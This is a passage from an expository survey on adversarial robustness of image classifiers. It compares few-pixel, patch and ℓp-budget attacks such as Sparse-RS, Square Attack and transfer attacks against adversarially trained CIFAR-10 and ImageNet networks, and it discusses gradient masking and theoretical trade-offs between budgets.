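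It is still unclear why GRS does better than Sparse-RS on sTRADES, since no measurement of single changes showed an advantage for the gradient there. Yet an earlier version of the attack became weaker when it chose pixels or colours at random instead of by gradient, by 1.1 and 2.3 points respectively. Running that version for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 made it stronger, lowering robust accuracy to 55.3% for sTRADES and 32.1% for sAT. The published figures for these networks are therefore above their true robust accuracy.

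### Patches within the pixel limit

Results for patches suggest that the published figures are much too high. Zhong and Liu also adapted the attacks in sAA to change small square patches instead of scattered pixels. Two patches of 3 by 3 pixels cover at most 18 pixels, so every image these patch attacks produce is also within the 20-pixel budget. On ImageNet-100, two patches of 10 by 10 pixels stay within the budget of 200. Robust accuracy against scattered pixels therefore cannot be higher than against these patches, provided the attacks are strong enough to find the adversarial examples.

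| Network | sAA, scattered pixels | sAA, two patches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 61.7% (20 pixels) | 46.7% (at most 18 pixels) |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | 61.2% (200 pixels) | 10.0% (at most 200 pixels) |

The networks appear to be the same in both tests, because their accuracies on unaltered pictures match exactly. If so, the true robust accuracy with 20 pixels is at most 46.7% for sTRADES, well below even the 58.0% from GRS. For the ImageNet-100 network, it is at most 10.0% with 200 pixels, so most of the apparent protection disappears.

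Gradients helped find these patches. On CIFAR-10, projected sPGD reduced the accuracy of sTRADES to 46.9%, while the patch version of Sparse-RS reduced it to 65.5%. On ImageNet-100, the same attacks reduced the accuracy of sAT to 10.6% and 27.8%, respectively. Scattered pixels gave the opposite result, so the gradients of these networks cannot be misleading in every kind of search.

Step size may be part of the reason. sPGD changed colours in steps 20 times smaller for patches than for scattered pixels. When Zhong and Liu used the larger steps for a single 5-by-5 patch, sTRADES's robust accuracy rose from 26.7% to 58.1%. They had compared step sizes for scattered pixels on a network trained with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes to a picture. Smaller steps might therefore also help sPGD fool sAT and sTRADES with scattered pixels.

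### Comparison with the 2016 figure

When Sparse-RS could change 10 pixels, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while the network trained with sAT kept 59.2%. This does not contradict the much smaller improvement of 1 to 2% that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported. Their 2016 test apparently reran LocSearchAdv on networks trained on images that LocSearchAdv had made. The sAT network was trained on sPGD images, with new ones made at every step, and then tested against a different search, Sparse-RS.

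LocSearchAdv could also alter far more pixels, up to 750. Sparse-RS reduced sAT's robust accuracy to 19.5% with only 30. With 750, that accuracy would probably be close to zero, so even a network as robust as sAT might have shown little improvement in the error rate used in the 2016 experiments.

The newer results count against the 2016 explanation that the training images were too unlike natural data. sPGD's training images contain up to 120 changed pixels and are no more natural than LocSearchAdv's, yet training on them greatly improved the network's resistance to a search not used in training. Running LocSearchAdv on the sAT network, once with a limit of 20 pixels and once with 750, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the pixel limit.

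## Does training against small changes everywhere protect against large changes at a few pixels?

Most adversarial training uses an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, so a few-pixel search differs from the training attacks in both its budget and its method. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way resist such a search better than ordinary networks do, but far less well than networks trained on strong few-pixel attacks. On ImageNet the gain is smaller. Two ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50s did no better than an ordinary one when the search could change 20 pixels, and only slightly better at 50.

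### How far apart are the budgets?

Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, almost the same as the largest change the ℓ∞ limit allows. But the one-pixel change moves three colour values by about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, while the ℓ∞ change moves all 3,072 values by the limit itself. Both changes are more than three times as long as the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

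A linear classifier gives a rough idea of what this means for training. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of the colour values, and the sizes of the weights add up to 3,072. The weight could be spread evenly, with 1 on each value, or sit entirely on the 60 values of 20 pixels, with 51.2 on each. The table gives the largest fall in the margin under each budget if every value has room to move by the full range. The ℓ1 budget limits the total size of the changes to 12.

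| Budget | Weight spread evenly | Weight on 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 96 | 96 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 28 | 198 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 12 | 614 |
| 20 pixels | 60 | 3,072 |

In a linear model, the damage from an ℓ∞ attack depends only on the total absolute weight across pixels. Training against it should reduce that total, which also weakens few-pixel attacks, but does not favour spreading the weight over more pixels. For the same total, ℓ2 attacks do more damage when the weight is concentrated on a few pixels, and ℓ1 attacks even more so. Training against either should therefore protect better against few-pixel attacks, to the extent that real networks behave like linear ones.

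Attacks under different budgets tend to produce very different images. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked ordinary networks under an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ budget, and no adversarial example from either attack fell within the other budget. But adversarial examples that satisfy both budgets can exist. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, also limited how much ℓ1 attacks could change each colour value. With an ℓ1 budget of 4, one attack fooled an ordinary WideResNet, a large convolutional network, on 96.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures the network had classified correctly. The attack still succeeded on 93.0% when no value could change by more than 8/255.

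Attacks on ordinary networks therefore do not need to concentrate their changes, although they usually do. Shirian and colleagues found more variation among adversarially trained networks. Changing more pixels can also make up for smaller changes to each one, and vice versa. Zhong and Liu attacked an ordinary ImageNet-100 network within a circle of 208 pixels. Its robust accuracy was 44.2% when each value could change by at most 8/255, and 8.8% when the limit was 64/255. When the attack covered 1,747 pixels in the shape of a letter A, robust accuracy fell to 2.0% with the 8/255 limit.

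### Partial protection on CIFAR-10

The November 2026 experiments in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also included networks trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. The table gives robust accuracy under Sparse-RS, the random search that uses only output scores. The last column instead gives the ℓ2-trained network's robust accuracy under sAA, which adds two gradient attacks to Sparse-RS. The ordinary and ℓ∞-trained networks are PreActResNet-18s, and the ℓ2-trained one is a ResNet-18, a closely related design.

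| Pixels | Ordinary | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained | ℓ2-trained, sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| 5 | 6.8% | 45.5% | 63.6% | 59.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 24.9% | 38.1% | 31.3% |
| 15 | – | 11.4% | 20.7% | 13.2% |
| 20 | – | 7.2% | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| 30 | – | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Sparse-RS needed to change 3 pixels on the ordinary network, 10 on the ℓ∞-trained one and 15 on the ℓ2-trained one to bring accuracy down to between 20% and 25%. sAT, the network trained on few-pixel attacks, still had 35.2% accuracy at 20 pixels. Training on small changes thus forced the attack to change considerably more pixels, but almost none of this protection remained at 30 pixels.

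The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ℓ∞-trained network also learned from artificially generated pictures, which may account for part of its advantage. The figures for 20 pixels, and those for the ordinary network at 5 and 10 pixels, come from 2,000 test pictures; the others come from 1,000. Sampling error is at most about 1.6 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference between 0.1% and 24.9%.

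Gradient masking does not seem to explain the gain either. On all nine ℓ∞- and ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the study, gradient-guided proposals led to improvements at least twice as often as the blind proposals of Sparse-RS. On sAT and sTRADES, they led to improvements slightly less often than blind proposals. But GRS, the search that combines gradient proposals with a check on the loss, lowered the ℓ∞-trained network's robust accuracy at 20 pixels from 7.2% to 4.6%, so some of the remaining accuracy was due to the limits of Sparse-RS.

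Zhong and Liu tested more networks on all 10,000 test pictures, with 20 changed pixels. The table gives the range for each group.

| Training budget | Networks | Unaltered | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 6.1–8.5% | 5.3–6.7% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 10.5–18.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ1, 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 24.6–25.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
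| Few-pixel, PGD₀ | 2 | 77.5–90.0% | 2.9–4.9% | 2.4–4.5% |

The ℓ1-trained networks did best, as the linear example suggests, but they also made the most errors on unaltered pictures. Zhong and Liu point out that the ℓ1 norm is the tightest convex approximation to a count of changed values, and that ℓ1 attacks produce fairly sparse changes. The order of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups is less certain, because every ℓ2-trained network did better than every ℓ∞-trained one under Sparse-RS, but the ranges overlap under sAA.

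The last row is the most surprising. The networks trained on PGD₀ had seen few-pixel changes in training, yet all four ℓ∞-trained networks resisted sAA better. This suggests that the strength of the training attack can matter more than whether it has the same budget as the test attack. sTRADES, which trains on a strong few-pixel attack, reached 61.7%, several times the best result in the table.

### Smaller gains on ImageNet

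The ImageNet results from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* are less encouraging. Each figure is the robust accuracy on 1,000 images under Sparse-RS. Each network's lead author is named in brackets.

| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 20.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ (Salman) | 19.8% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ (Wong) | 17.9% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
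| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ (Salman) | 12.7% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| XCiT-S12, ℓ∞ (Debenedetti) | 51.2% | 40.3% | 34.0% |

At 20 pixels, the difference between the ordinary ResNet-50 and its ℓ∞-trained counterparts is within sampling error. The gap of about four points at 50 pixels is probably real, but small. Adversarial training usually causes more errors on unaltered images, and these also lower robust accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained networks may therefore have misclassified more images before the attack and fewer because of it, which would explain why they are level or behind at 20 pixels but ahead at 100.

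The ℓ2 length of the changes cannot explain why so little protection carries over. With the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, the largest ℓ∞ change to a 224 by 224 image has a length of 6.1, which is not much less than the 7.7 for turning 20 pixels from black to white. On CIFAR-10, the 20-pixel change is more than four times as long as the largest ℓ∞ change. If length were the explanation, protection should carry over better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

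How the networks respond to a full change of colour may matter more. On the ResNet-18 and the Wong ResNet-50, the study examined the 0.1% of unused pixels that the gradient ranked highest. Based on the gradient, repainting one of these pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. How these networks respond to tiny changes, which ℓ∞ training works on, is evidently a poor guide to how they respond to large ones.

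XCiT is the exception, with 40.3% at 50 pixels. It is a transformer, which combines information from across the whole image instead of building up from small filters. Part of its lead comes from the attack, since sAA brought it down to 28.4% and GRS to 26.4%. Both are still far above the results for the convolutional networks. The study includes no ordinarily trained XCiT, so the lead could come from the design, the training recipe or the ℓ∞ budget.

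Other evidence makes the design a plausible cause. Kumar and Agarwal (*The Unseen Adversaries*, 2026) added ready-made adversarial patches to ImageNet photographs and tested ordinarily trained networks on them. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. However, the patches had been built against convolutional networks, so the comparison favours the transformer.

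### Can robustness to one budget rule out robustness to another?

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple model, protection against small changes everywhere conflicts with protection against a large change in one place. Every example in the model belongs to class +1 or −1, with equal probability, and has two kinds of features:

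- One strong feature equals the class with probability p, which is at least one half, and otherwise has the opposite sign.
- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the class, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With d = 3,072 and α = 3, η is only 0.054, so a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class. But the sum of all the weak features averages 166 for class +1, with a standard deviation of 55, and its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

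A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, but an attacker can reverse its answer by moving that one feature by 2. A classifier that adds up the weak features easily withstands a change of that size to any one feature, but it is vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attack. Shifting every weak feature by 2η, or about 0.11, moves the average sum from 166 to −166 and makes nearly every answer wrong.

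Tramèr and Boneh showed that no classifier can avoid this conflict. Any classifier's error, averaged over ℓ∞ attacks of size 2η and ℓ1 attacks of size 2, is at least 50%, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

To see why, suppose one attack lowers the weak features of a class +1 example by 2η, so that they look like those of class −1. The strong feature still equals +1 with probability p. A second attack reverses the strong feature of a class −1 example, an ℓ1 change of 2. That feature now also equals +1 with probability p, and the weak features still look like those of class −1. The two altered examples follow the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The second attack changes only one feature, so the argument also applies to a few-pixel budget.

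The proof depends on having only one strong feature. Suppose there were 101 independent ones, each correct 90% of the time. A majority vote among them would usually still be right after an attacker reversed 20 of them, and changes of 0.11 could not reverse any. Photographs contain a lot of repeated information, so they may be closer to this case. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their model is much simpler than real data.

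Experiments on CIFAR-10 show a partial conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and robustness to ℓ1 attacks. A network trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 71.0% under that budget. This fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also use an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8 and pick whichever attack worked on each image. Training on the ℓ1 budget carried over much better, giving 66.2% robust accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks. An ordinary network had 0.0% under either.

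On handwritten digits, ℓ∞ training gave hardly any protection against ℓ2 attacks, with a robust accuracy of 11.3% compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to filters in the first layer that respond only when a pixel's value exceeds a threshold. Most pixels in a digit image have the value 0, and an ℓ∞ attack with the usual limit of 0.3 cannot raise them above the threshold. An ℓ2 attack can, by making larger changes to fewer pixels. PGD misses these changes because the gradient is zero below the threshold, but attacks that use only the predicted class find them. Mądry and colleagues, who tested their digit network with PGD, therefore probably overestimated its robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

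### What other theory adds

How general the conflict appears to be depends on the model. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already found a conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets for two classes on concentric spheres. If a classifier learns the best boundary against ℓ∞ changes, an ℓ2 change proportional to 1/√d is enough to fool it. The paper concludes that, in general, no single boundary is optimally robust in all norms. A boundary could still be good in several norms without being the best in any.

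*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) describes a setting in which the classifier that best resists ℓ2 changes also best resists ℓ∞ changes. This classifier compares a single input value with a threshold, so the most efficient attack changes only that value. Both budgets allow the same change to it, but only because the result assumes that they have the same numerical limit. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ2 limit is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit, so an ℓ2 attacker could change the value much more.

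Croce and Hein give a formula for the ℓ2 changes a classifier must withstand if it is provably safe against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes. If no ℓ1 change up to 12 and no ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 can alter its answer for a CIFAR-10 picture, then no ℓ2 change up to 0.22 can either, or up to 0.61 if the classifier is linear. The ℓ1 guarantee would also cover any change to four pixels, since each pixel adds at most 3 to the sum of the changes, but not every change to 20 pixels, where the sum can reach 60.

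In the same work, Croce and Hein cite earlier studies for the view that ℓ∞-trained networks are no more robust than normal ones to small changes in other norms. The CIFAR-10 results from Sparse-RS show that this does not always hold. The theory does not predict how much protection will carry over on photographs, so only experiments can determine that.

### Patches that training never used

Adversarial patches are another kind of large, local change. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) defines the patch budget as letting the attacker choose any colours within a region of fixed size, anywhere in the image. This is a special case of the few-pixel budget in which all the changed pixels are in one block, though the blocks are often much larger than 20 pixels.

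In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) built ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of an image, to make three ordinary networks answer with a chosen label such as "banana" or "sock". They then tested the patches on other networks. Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s lost about as much accuracy as ordinary networks did, but almost never gave the attacker's label. Patches built against the adversarially trained networks themselves might do more damage.

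More recent evidence comes from object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked three detectors with full access to their gradients. AdvPatch places a patch on a person, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover most of the person's clothing with a pattern. The table gives the average precision for detecting people under attack, in per cent (higher is better).

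| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ℓ∞ | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, ℓ∞ | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, ℓ∞ | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

ℓ∞ training helped Faster R-CNN against all three attacks, although it had met neither patches nor patterned clothing. On FCOS it helped against clothing but made the patch attack more effective, and on DN-DETR it was the other way round. The recipe also matters. A second method of ℓ∞ training gave Faster R-CNN nearly the same precision under AdvPatch, at 54.6%, but only 1.4% under AdvTexture. Whether protection carries over to a patch thus seems to depend on the detector and the details of training as much as on the budget.

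Training on patches does not guarantee protection against new ones either. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on square patches alone, its precision under AdvPatch was 35.4%, slightly below the ordinary detector's 37.3%. Kumar and Agarwal found a similar weakness in classifiers that only detect whether an image contains a patch. When the training data included the patch, the best classifier was right on about 99% of images. For patches not used in training, the best average accuracy was 77% on ImageNet and 80% on COCO, another photograph collection.

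The earlier results for sTRADES showed that training on scattered pixels protects only partly against patches. Under a single 5-by-5-pixel patch, the sTRADES network had a robust accuracy of 26.7%, compared with 1.7% for the ordinary network and 55.9% for a network that Zhong and Liu trained on patches of that size.

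## Do search attacks succeed when they stay within the budget used in training?

Search attacks can succeed within the training budget, but on well-trained networks the best ones fool about as many pictures as PGD does. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at the usual limit of 8/255, two searches each fooled about 48% of the pictures the network classified correctly, compared with 47.2% for PGD. Because these tests keep the training budget and change only the attack method, they show whether PGD missed many adversarial examples.

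### Searching the corners of the budget

An ℓ∞ budget gives a search far more choices than a few-pixel budget. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) reduce the choices by considering only the corners of the budget, where every colour value is raised or lowered by the full limit. If the loss were a weighted sum of the colour values, the most damaging change would always be at a corner, and they found that PGD's changes mostly end up there too.

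There are still about 10⁹²⁵ corners, so the search begins with blocks of pixels:

1. Divide each of the three colour channels into blocks of 4 by 4 values, 192 blocks in all. Lower every block by the full limit.
2. Raise the block that increases the loss most. Continue until raising another block no longer helps.
3. Go back through the raised blocks, and lower again any whose lowering now increases the loss.
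4. Split every block into four smaller ones and return to step 2, until the network's answer is wrong or the search has used 20,000 queries.

To save queries, the search stores the last measured gain for each block and remeasures only the most promising block. This shortcut is safe if a block's gain never grows as other blocks change, but gains can grow, so the search can overlook good combinations. In a small example from Moon and colleagues, a classifier has two input values. Raising the second increases the loss by 0.57 if the first is low and by 1.43 if the first is high.

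*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) also moves blocks of values between the two ends of the budget. It tests each block separately to find which end gives the true class a lower probability, then applies the chosen changes together. On a linear classifier, one pass would find the most damaging change. Networks are not linear, so DeepSearch repeats the process from the new picture with smaller blocks.

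### How Square Attack works

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, relies on random proposals and a strict acceptance rule, much like Sparse-RS. Under an ℓ∞ budget it takes these steps:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower red, green and blue by the full limit, choosing each direction at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose a direction at random and move all values of that colour in the square to that edge of the budget.
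3. Query the network and compute the margin. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise restore the previous version.
4. Repeat with new squares until the network's answer is wrong or the queries run out. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

With a limit of 8/255, the attack can only change a value of 120 in the frog picture to 112 or 128, so it uses almost the whole budget from the first query. With the usual settings, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3 pixels wide during the search on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

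Square changes are well suited to attacking convolutional networks because the networks' filters are also small squares. A change affects a filter's output most if it can alter every pixel under the filter. A 3-by-3 filter fits inside a 4-by-4 square in four positions, but it doesn't fit inside a 2-by-8 rectangle of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, the shape closest to a square fits the most filter positions.

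On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for a version that changed the same number of scattered pixels in independent random directions. Starting from stripes instead of random noise reduced the median number of queries from 26 to 11.

A failed search does not show that a picture is safe. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the attack approaches a point where the gradient is zero, provided the loss is smooth and the search is not limited by a budget. That point may be only a local optimum.

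### Results on PGD-trained networks

Moon et al. and Zhang et al. attacked the same CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet that Mądry's group trained with PGD and published as a challenge. Zhang et al. also trained a network with PGD at 8/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits. The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures that each attack caused the network to misclassify, out of 1,000 per test. A range means that the two groups got different results for the same attack.

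| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.2% | – |
| DeepSearch | 47.7% | 83.1% |
| Moon and colleagues' search | 47.4–48.0% | 78.9% |
| SimBA | 41.2% | 65.9% |
| Bandits | 38.6–39.2% | 55.3% |
| NES | 29.5–30.1% | 40.5% |

NES and Bandits estimate the gradient from queries, and SimBA adds or subtracts small steps along directions from a fixed set. All the attacks except PGD could make up to 20,000 queries per picture.

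On CIFAR-10, the best search attack beat PGD by 0.8 points, or eight pictures in a thousand, which could easily be chance. Adversarial training also helped against search attacks it never used. DeepSearch fooled an ordinary WideResNet on every picture, with an average of 247 queries. It fooled the PGD-trained network on fewer than half, and its successes took an average of 963 queries.

The SVHN result is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues report no PGD result for this network. The network classified 93.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, so DeepSearch reduced its robust accuracy to about 16%. If PGD did similar damage, the training produced little robustness, but if PGD fooled far fewer pictures, the network's gradients would be misleading.

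On MNIST, where the usual ℓ∞ limit is 0.3 of the full pixel range, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image, with up to 20,000 queries per run. Mądry and colleagues' network kept a robust accuracy of 88.25%, almost the same as the 88.13% under the best earlier attack, which was gradient-based. On a network trained with TRADES, the ℓ∞ counterpart of sTRADES, Square Attack reduced the lowest known robust accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%.

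A later gradient attack, GAMA, came within 0.01 points of that result. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) reported 92.57% for the TRADES digit network after 1,000 restarts. A random search and a gradient attack can fail in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence that few adversarial examples remain undiscovered on this network.

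### What a small or large difference means

PGD and a search attack with the same budget look for adversarial examples among the same altered pictures. If PGD training has worked, following the gradient should find most of the damaging changes, and a search should find few others. If a search fools the classifier on many pictures where PGD did not, that is a sign of gradient masking.

This reasoning holds only if the search is strong. NES fooled the CIFAR-10 network on only about 30% of the pictures, but its failures don't show whether there is masking, because PGD had already done better. Agreement between two attacks is also weaker evidence if both tend to miss the same adversarial examples. The search by Moon and colleagues tries only the corners of the budget, and PGD mostly ends up at corners too, so neither would be likely to find an adversarial example that exists only in the interior.

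Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are clear cases of masking. Both defences penalise the network's scores instead of training on attacked pictures. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the network trained with logit squeezing kept 70.6% robust accuracy after one run of PGD. A single run of Square Attack reduced this to 2.6%, while PGD took 10,000 random restarts to reduce it to 5.0%.

GenAttack, an earlier gradient-free attack, uses a genetic algorithm that keeps a group of altered pictures, combines the most successful ones and adds random changes. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, it reduced the robust accuracy of defences that rely on randomness or coarser colour values, both of which make gradients less useful. It also succeeded on ImageNet against ensemble adversarial training, in which some training pictures come from one-step attacks on other networks.

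Closing a moderate gap does not always require a search. AutoAttack runs two improved versions of PGD, then FAB, and finally Square Attack. FAB is a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change. Sriramanan and colleagues compared AutoAttack with PGD and GAMA on several CIFAR-10 networks. GAMA follows the gradient of a margin loss, but at first it also rewards any change in the network's predicted probabilities, which smooths the loss. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for three ResNet-18s. GAT is a one-step form of adversarial training that uses the same smoothing idea.

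| Training | PGD, 500 steps | GAMA, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.96% | 44.94% | 44.57% |
| TRADES | 52.16% | 48.95% | 48.75% |
| GAT | 53.08% | 47.76% | 47.30% |

AutoAttack found 2 to 6 points more errors than PGD, but GAMA alone found nearly all of them. These networks' gradients were therefore still useful, and plain PGD had used them poorly.

### The exception on MNIST

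The MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues resisted Square Attack well under the ℓ∞ budget but did far worse against its ℓ2 version. The ℓ2 test differs from training in its budget as well as its attack method. An ℓ2 budget of 2.5 allows six pixels to change from black to white, whereas ℓ∞ training never changed a pixel by more than 0.3 of that range.

The ℓ2 version of Square Attack has to move its changes around, because larger changes in one place leave less budget for the rest of the image. At each step it picks two random square windows, removes the changes in one, and uses the freed budget to add a pattern with two opposite peaks in the other. As before, it keeps the result only if the margin falls.

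The table gives the robust accuracy of these networks. Square Attack and SignHunter each had 10,000 queries per picture. SignHunter is a search that flips the direction of changes in groups of values.

| ℓ2 limit | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

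When PGD runs from one starting point, the networks seem to resist most ℓ2 attacks of size 2.5, but Square Attack fools them on nearly every picture. The PGD results alone give reason to doubt the one-start figure, because accuracy falls steeply with 100 starts, which shows that PGD's success depended heavily on where it began. These results fit Tramèr and Boneh's explanation that the first-layer filters don't respond to small changes to dark pixels.

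Their explanation also fits SignHunter's failure. Its ℓ2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, which is only 0.09 for a limit of 2.5 and 784 pixels. Changes this small are well within what the networks had learned to withstand. So even an attack that uses no gradients can give a badly misleading result if it searches only part of the budget.

Most images that fooled the networks here must contain some change larger than 0.3, unless the ℓ∞ attacks missed many adversarial examples. The result therefore does not contradict the 88.25% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget.

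### Searches and transfer attacks on ImageNet

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and 5,000 pictures. Nine were transfer attacks, which rely on substitute networks alone. The other four used queries, but in different ways:

- Square Attack uses the target's scores and no substitute.
- SignFlip uses only the target's predicted class. It starts from a picture that already fools the network, then repeatedly shrinks the change and reverses it at random places.
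- TREMBA trains a generator of altered pictures on substitute networks, then uses queries to search among the generator's outputs.
- BASES attacks a group of substitutes together and uses queries to decide how much weight each one should get.

The table gives their success rates against five networks. The three ResNets had standard adversarial training. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer, are larger and were trained with much more elaborate recipes. For comparison, the last two columns give the best result of any transfer attack on each network and the result for AutoAttack. The transfer attacks include a tenth attack that was added in the study for this purpose.

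| Network | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES | Best transfer attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.58% | 4.60% | 4.06% | 2.36% | 2.27% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.05% | 4.29% | 3.56% | 2.83% | 2.92% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 15.09% | 3.79% | 3.22% | 2.35% | 2.78% | 42.87% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8.90% | 1.63% | 1.34% | 1.38% | 1.04% | 28.01% |
| Swin-L | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% | 1.14% | 25.98% |

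Square Attack was clearly the strongest of the black-box attacks on all five networks, but it succeeded only about a third as often as AutoAttack. Part of the difference comes from Square Attack's limit of 1,000 queries per picture, a tenth of what Andriushchenko and colleagues had allowed on ImageNet. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, so its large lead also suggests that these networks' gradients still lead to many adversarial examples.

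It is unclear how much adversarial training reduced Square Attack's success. Djilani and colleagues report a fall from 79.04% to 16.06%, but they also link a 79% success rate to tests with a limit of 16/255 and twice as many queries. The reduction is clearer for the two attacks that combine queries with substitute models. With the limit at 4/255 throughout, TREMBA's success rate was 89.56% against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 3.56% against an adversarially trained one, while BASES's fell from 81.08% to 2.83%.

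LGV, a transfer attack that uses many slightly different copies of its substitute model, shows the most striking fall. Its success rate was 87.39% against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.17% against an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Those networks differ in size as well as training, but in another test by Djilani and colleagues both targets were ResNet-50s and the rate still fell from 90.11% to 1.33%, so network size cannot be the main reason.

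The low transfer rates reflect the choice of substitutes as much as the robustness of the targets. The substitutes in these tests had ordinary training, and their gradients pointed in quite different directions from those of the adversarially trained networks. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained substitutes, the success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, above Square Attack's 8.65%. The best transfer success rate against the robust ResNet-18 rose from about 2% to 14.4%. An attacker who knows that the target was adversarially trained can therefore succeed much more often by choosing a substitute with similar training.

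Some attacks also succeeded more often with a larger budget. TREMBA's success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose from 3.56% at 4/255 to 9.52% at 8/255 and 32.67% at 16/255.

### How much vulnerability remains

When Djilani and colleagues made their comparison, Swin-L ranked first for ImageNet on RobustBench, with a robust accuracy of 59.56% at a budget of 4/255. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 ranked 18th, with 34.96%, and the ResNet-18 ranked 21st, with 25.32%.

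The ranking does not always predict resistance to black-box attacks. The second-ranked network combines the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. BASES fooled it on 4.77% of images, compared with 1.26% for Swin-L and 2.36% for the much lower-ranked ResNet-18. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network makes the combination more vulnerable because it resembles the substitute networks BASES uses to build its attack images.

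On CIFAR-10, Sriramanan and colleagues compared ten networks in 2020 at the larger limit of 8/255. The best also kept 59.56% accuracy under their strongest version of GAMA, and it was also trained on extra images. A PGD-trained ResNet-50 in the same comparison kept 49.41%, so a known gradient attack defeated it on about half the test set without any new search.

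## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

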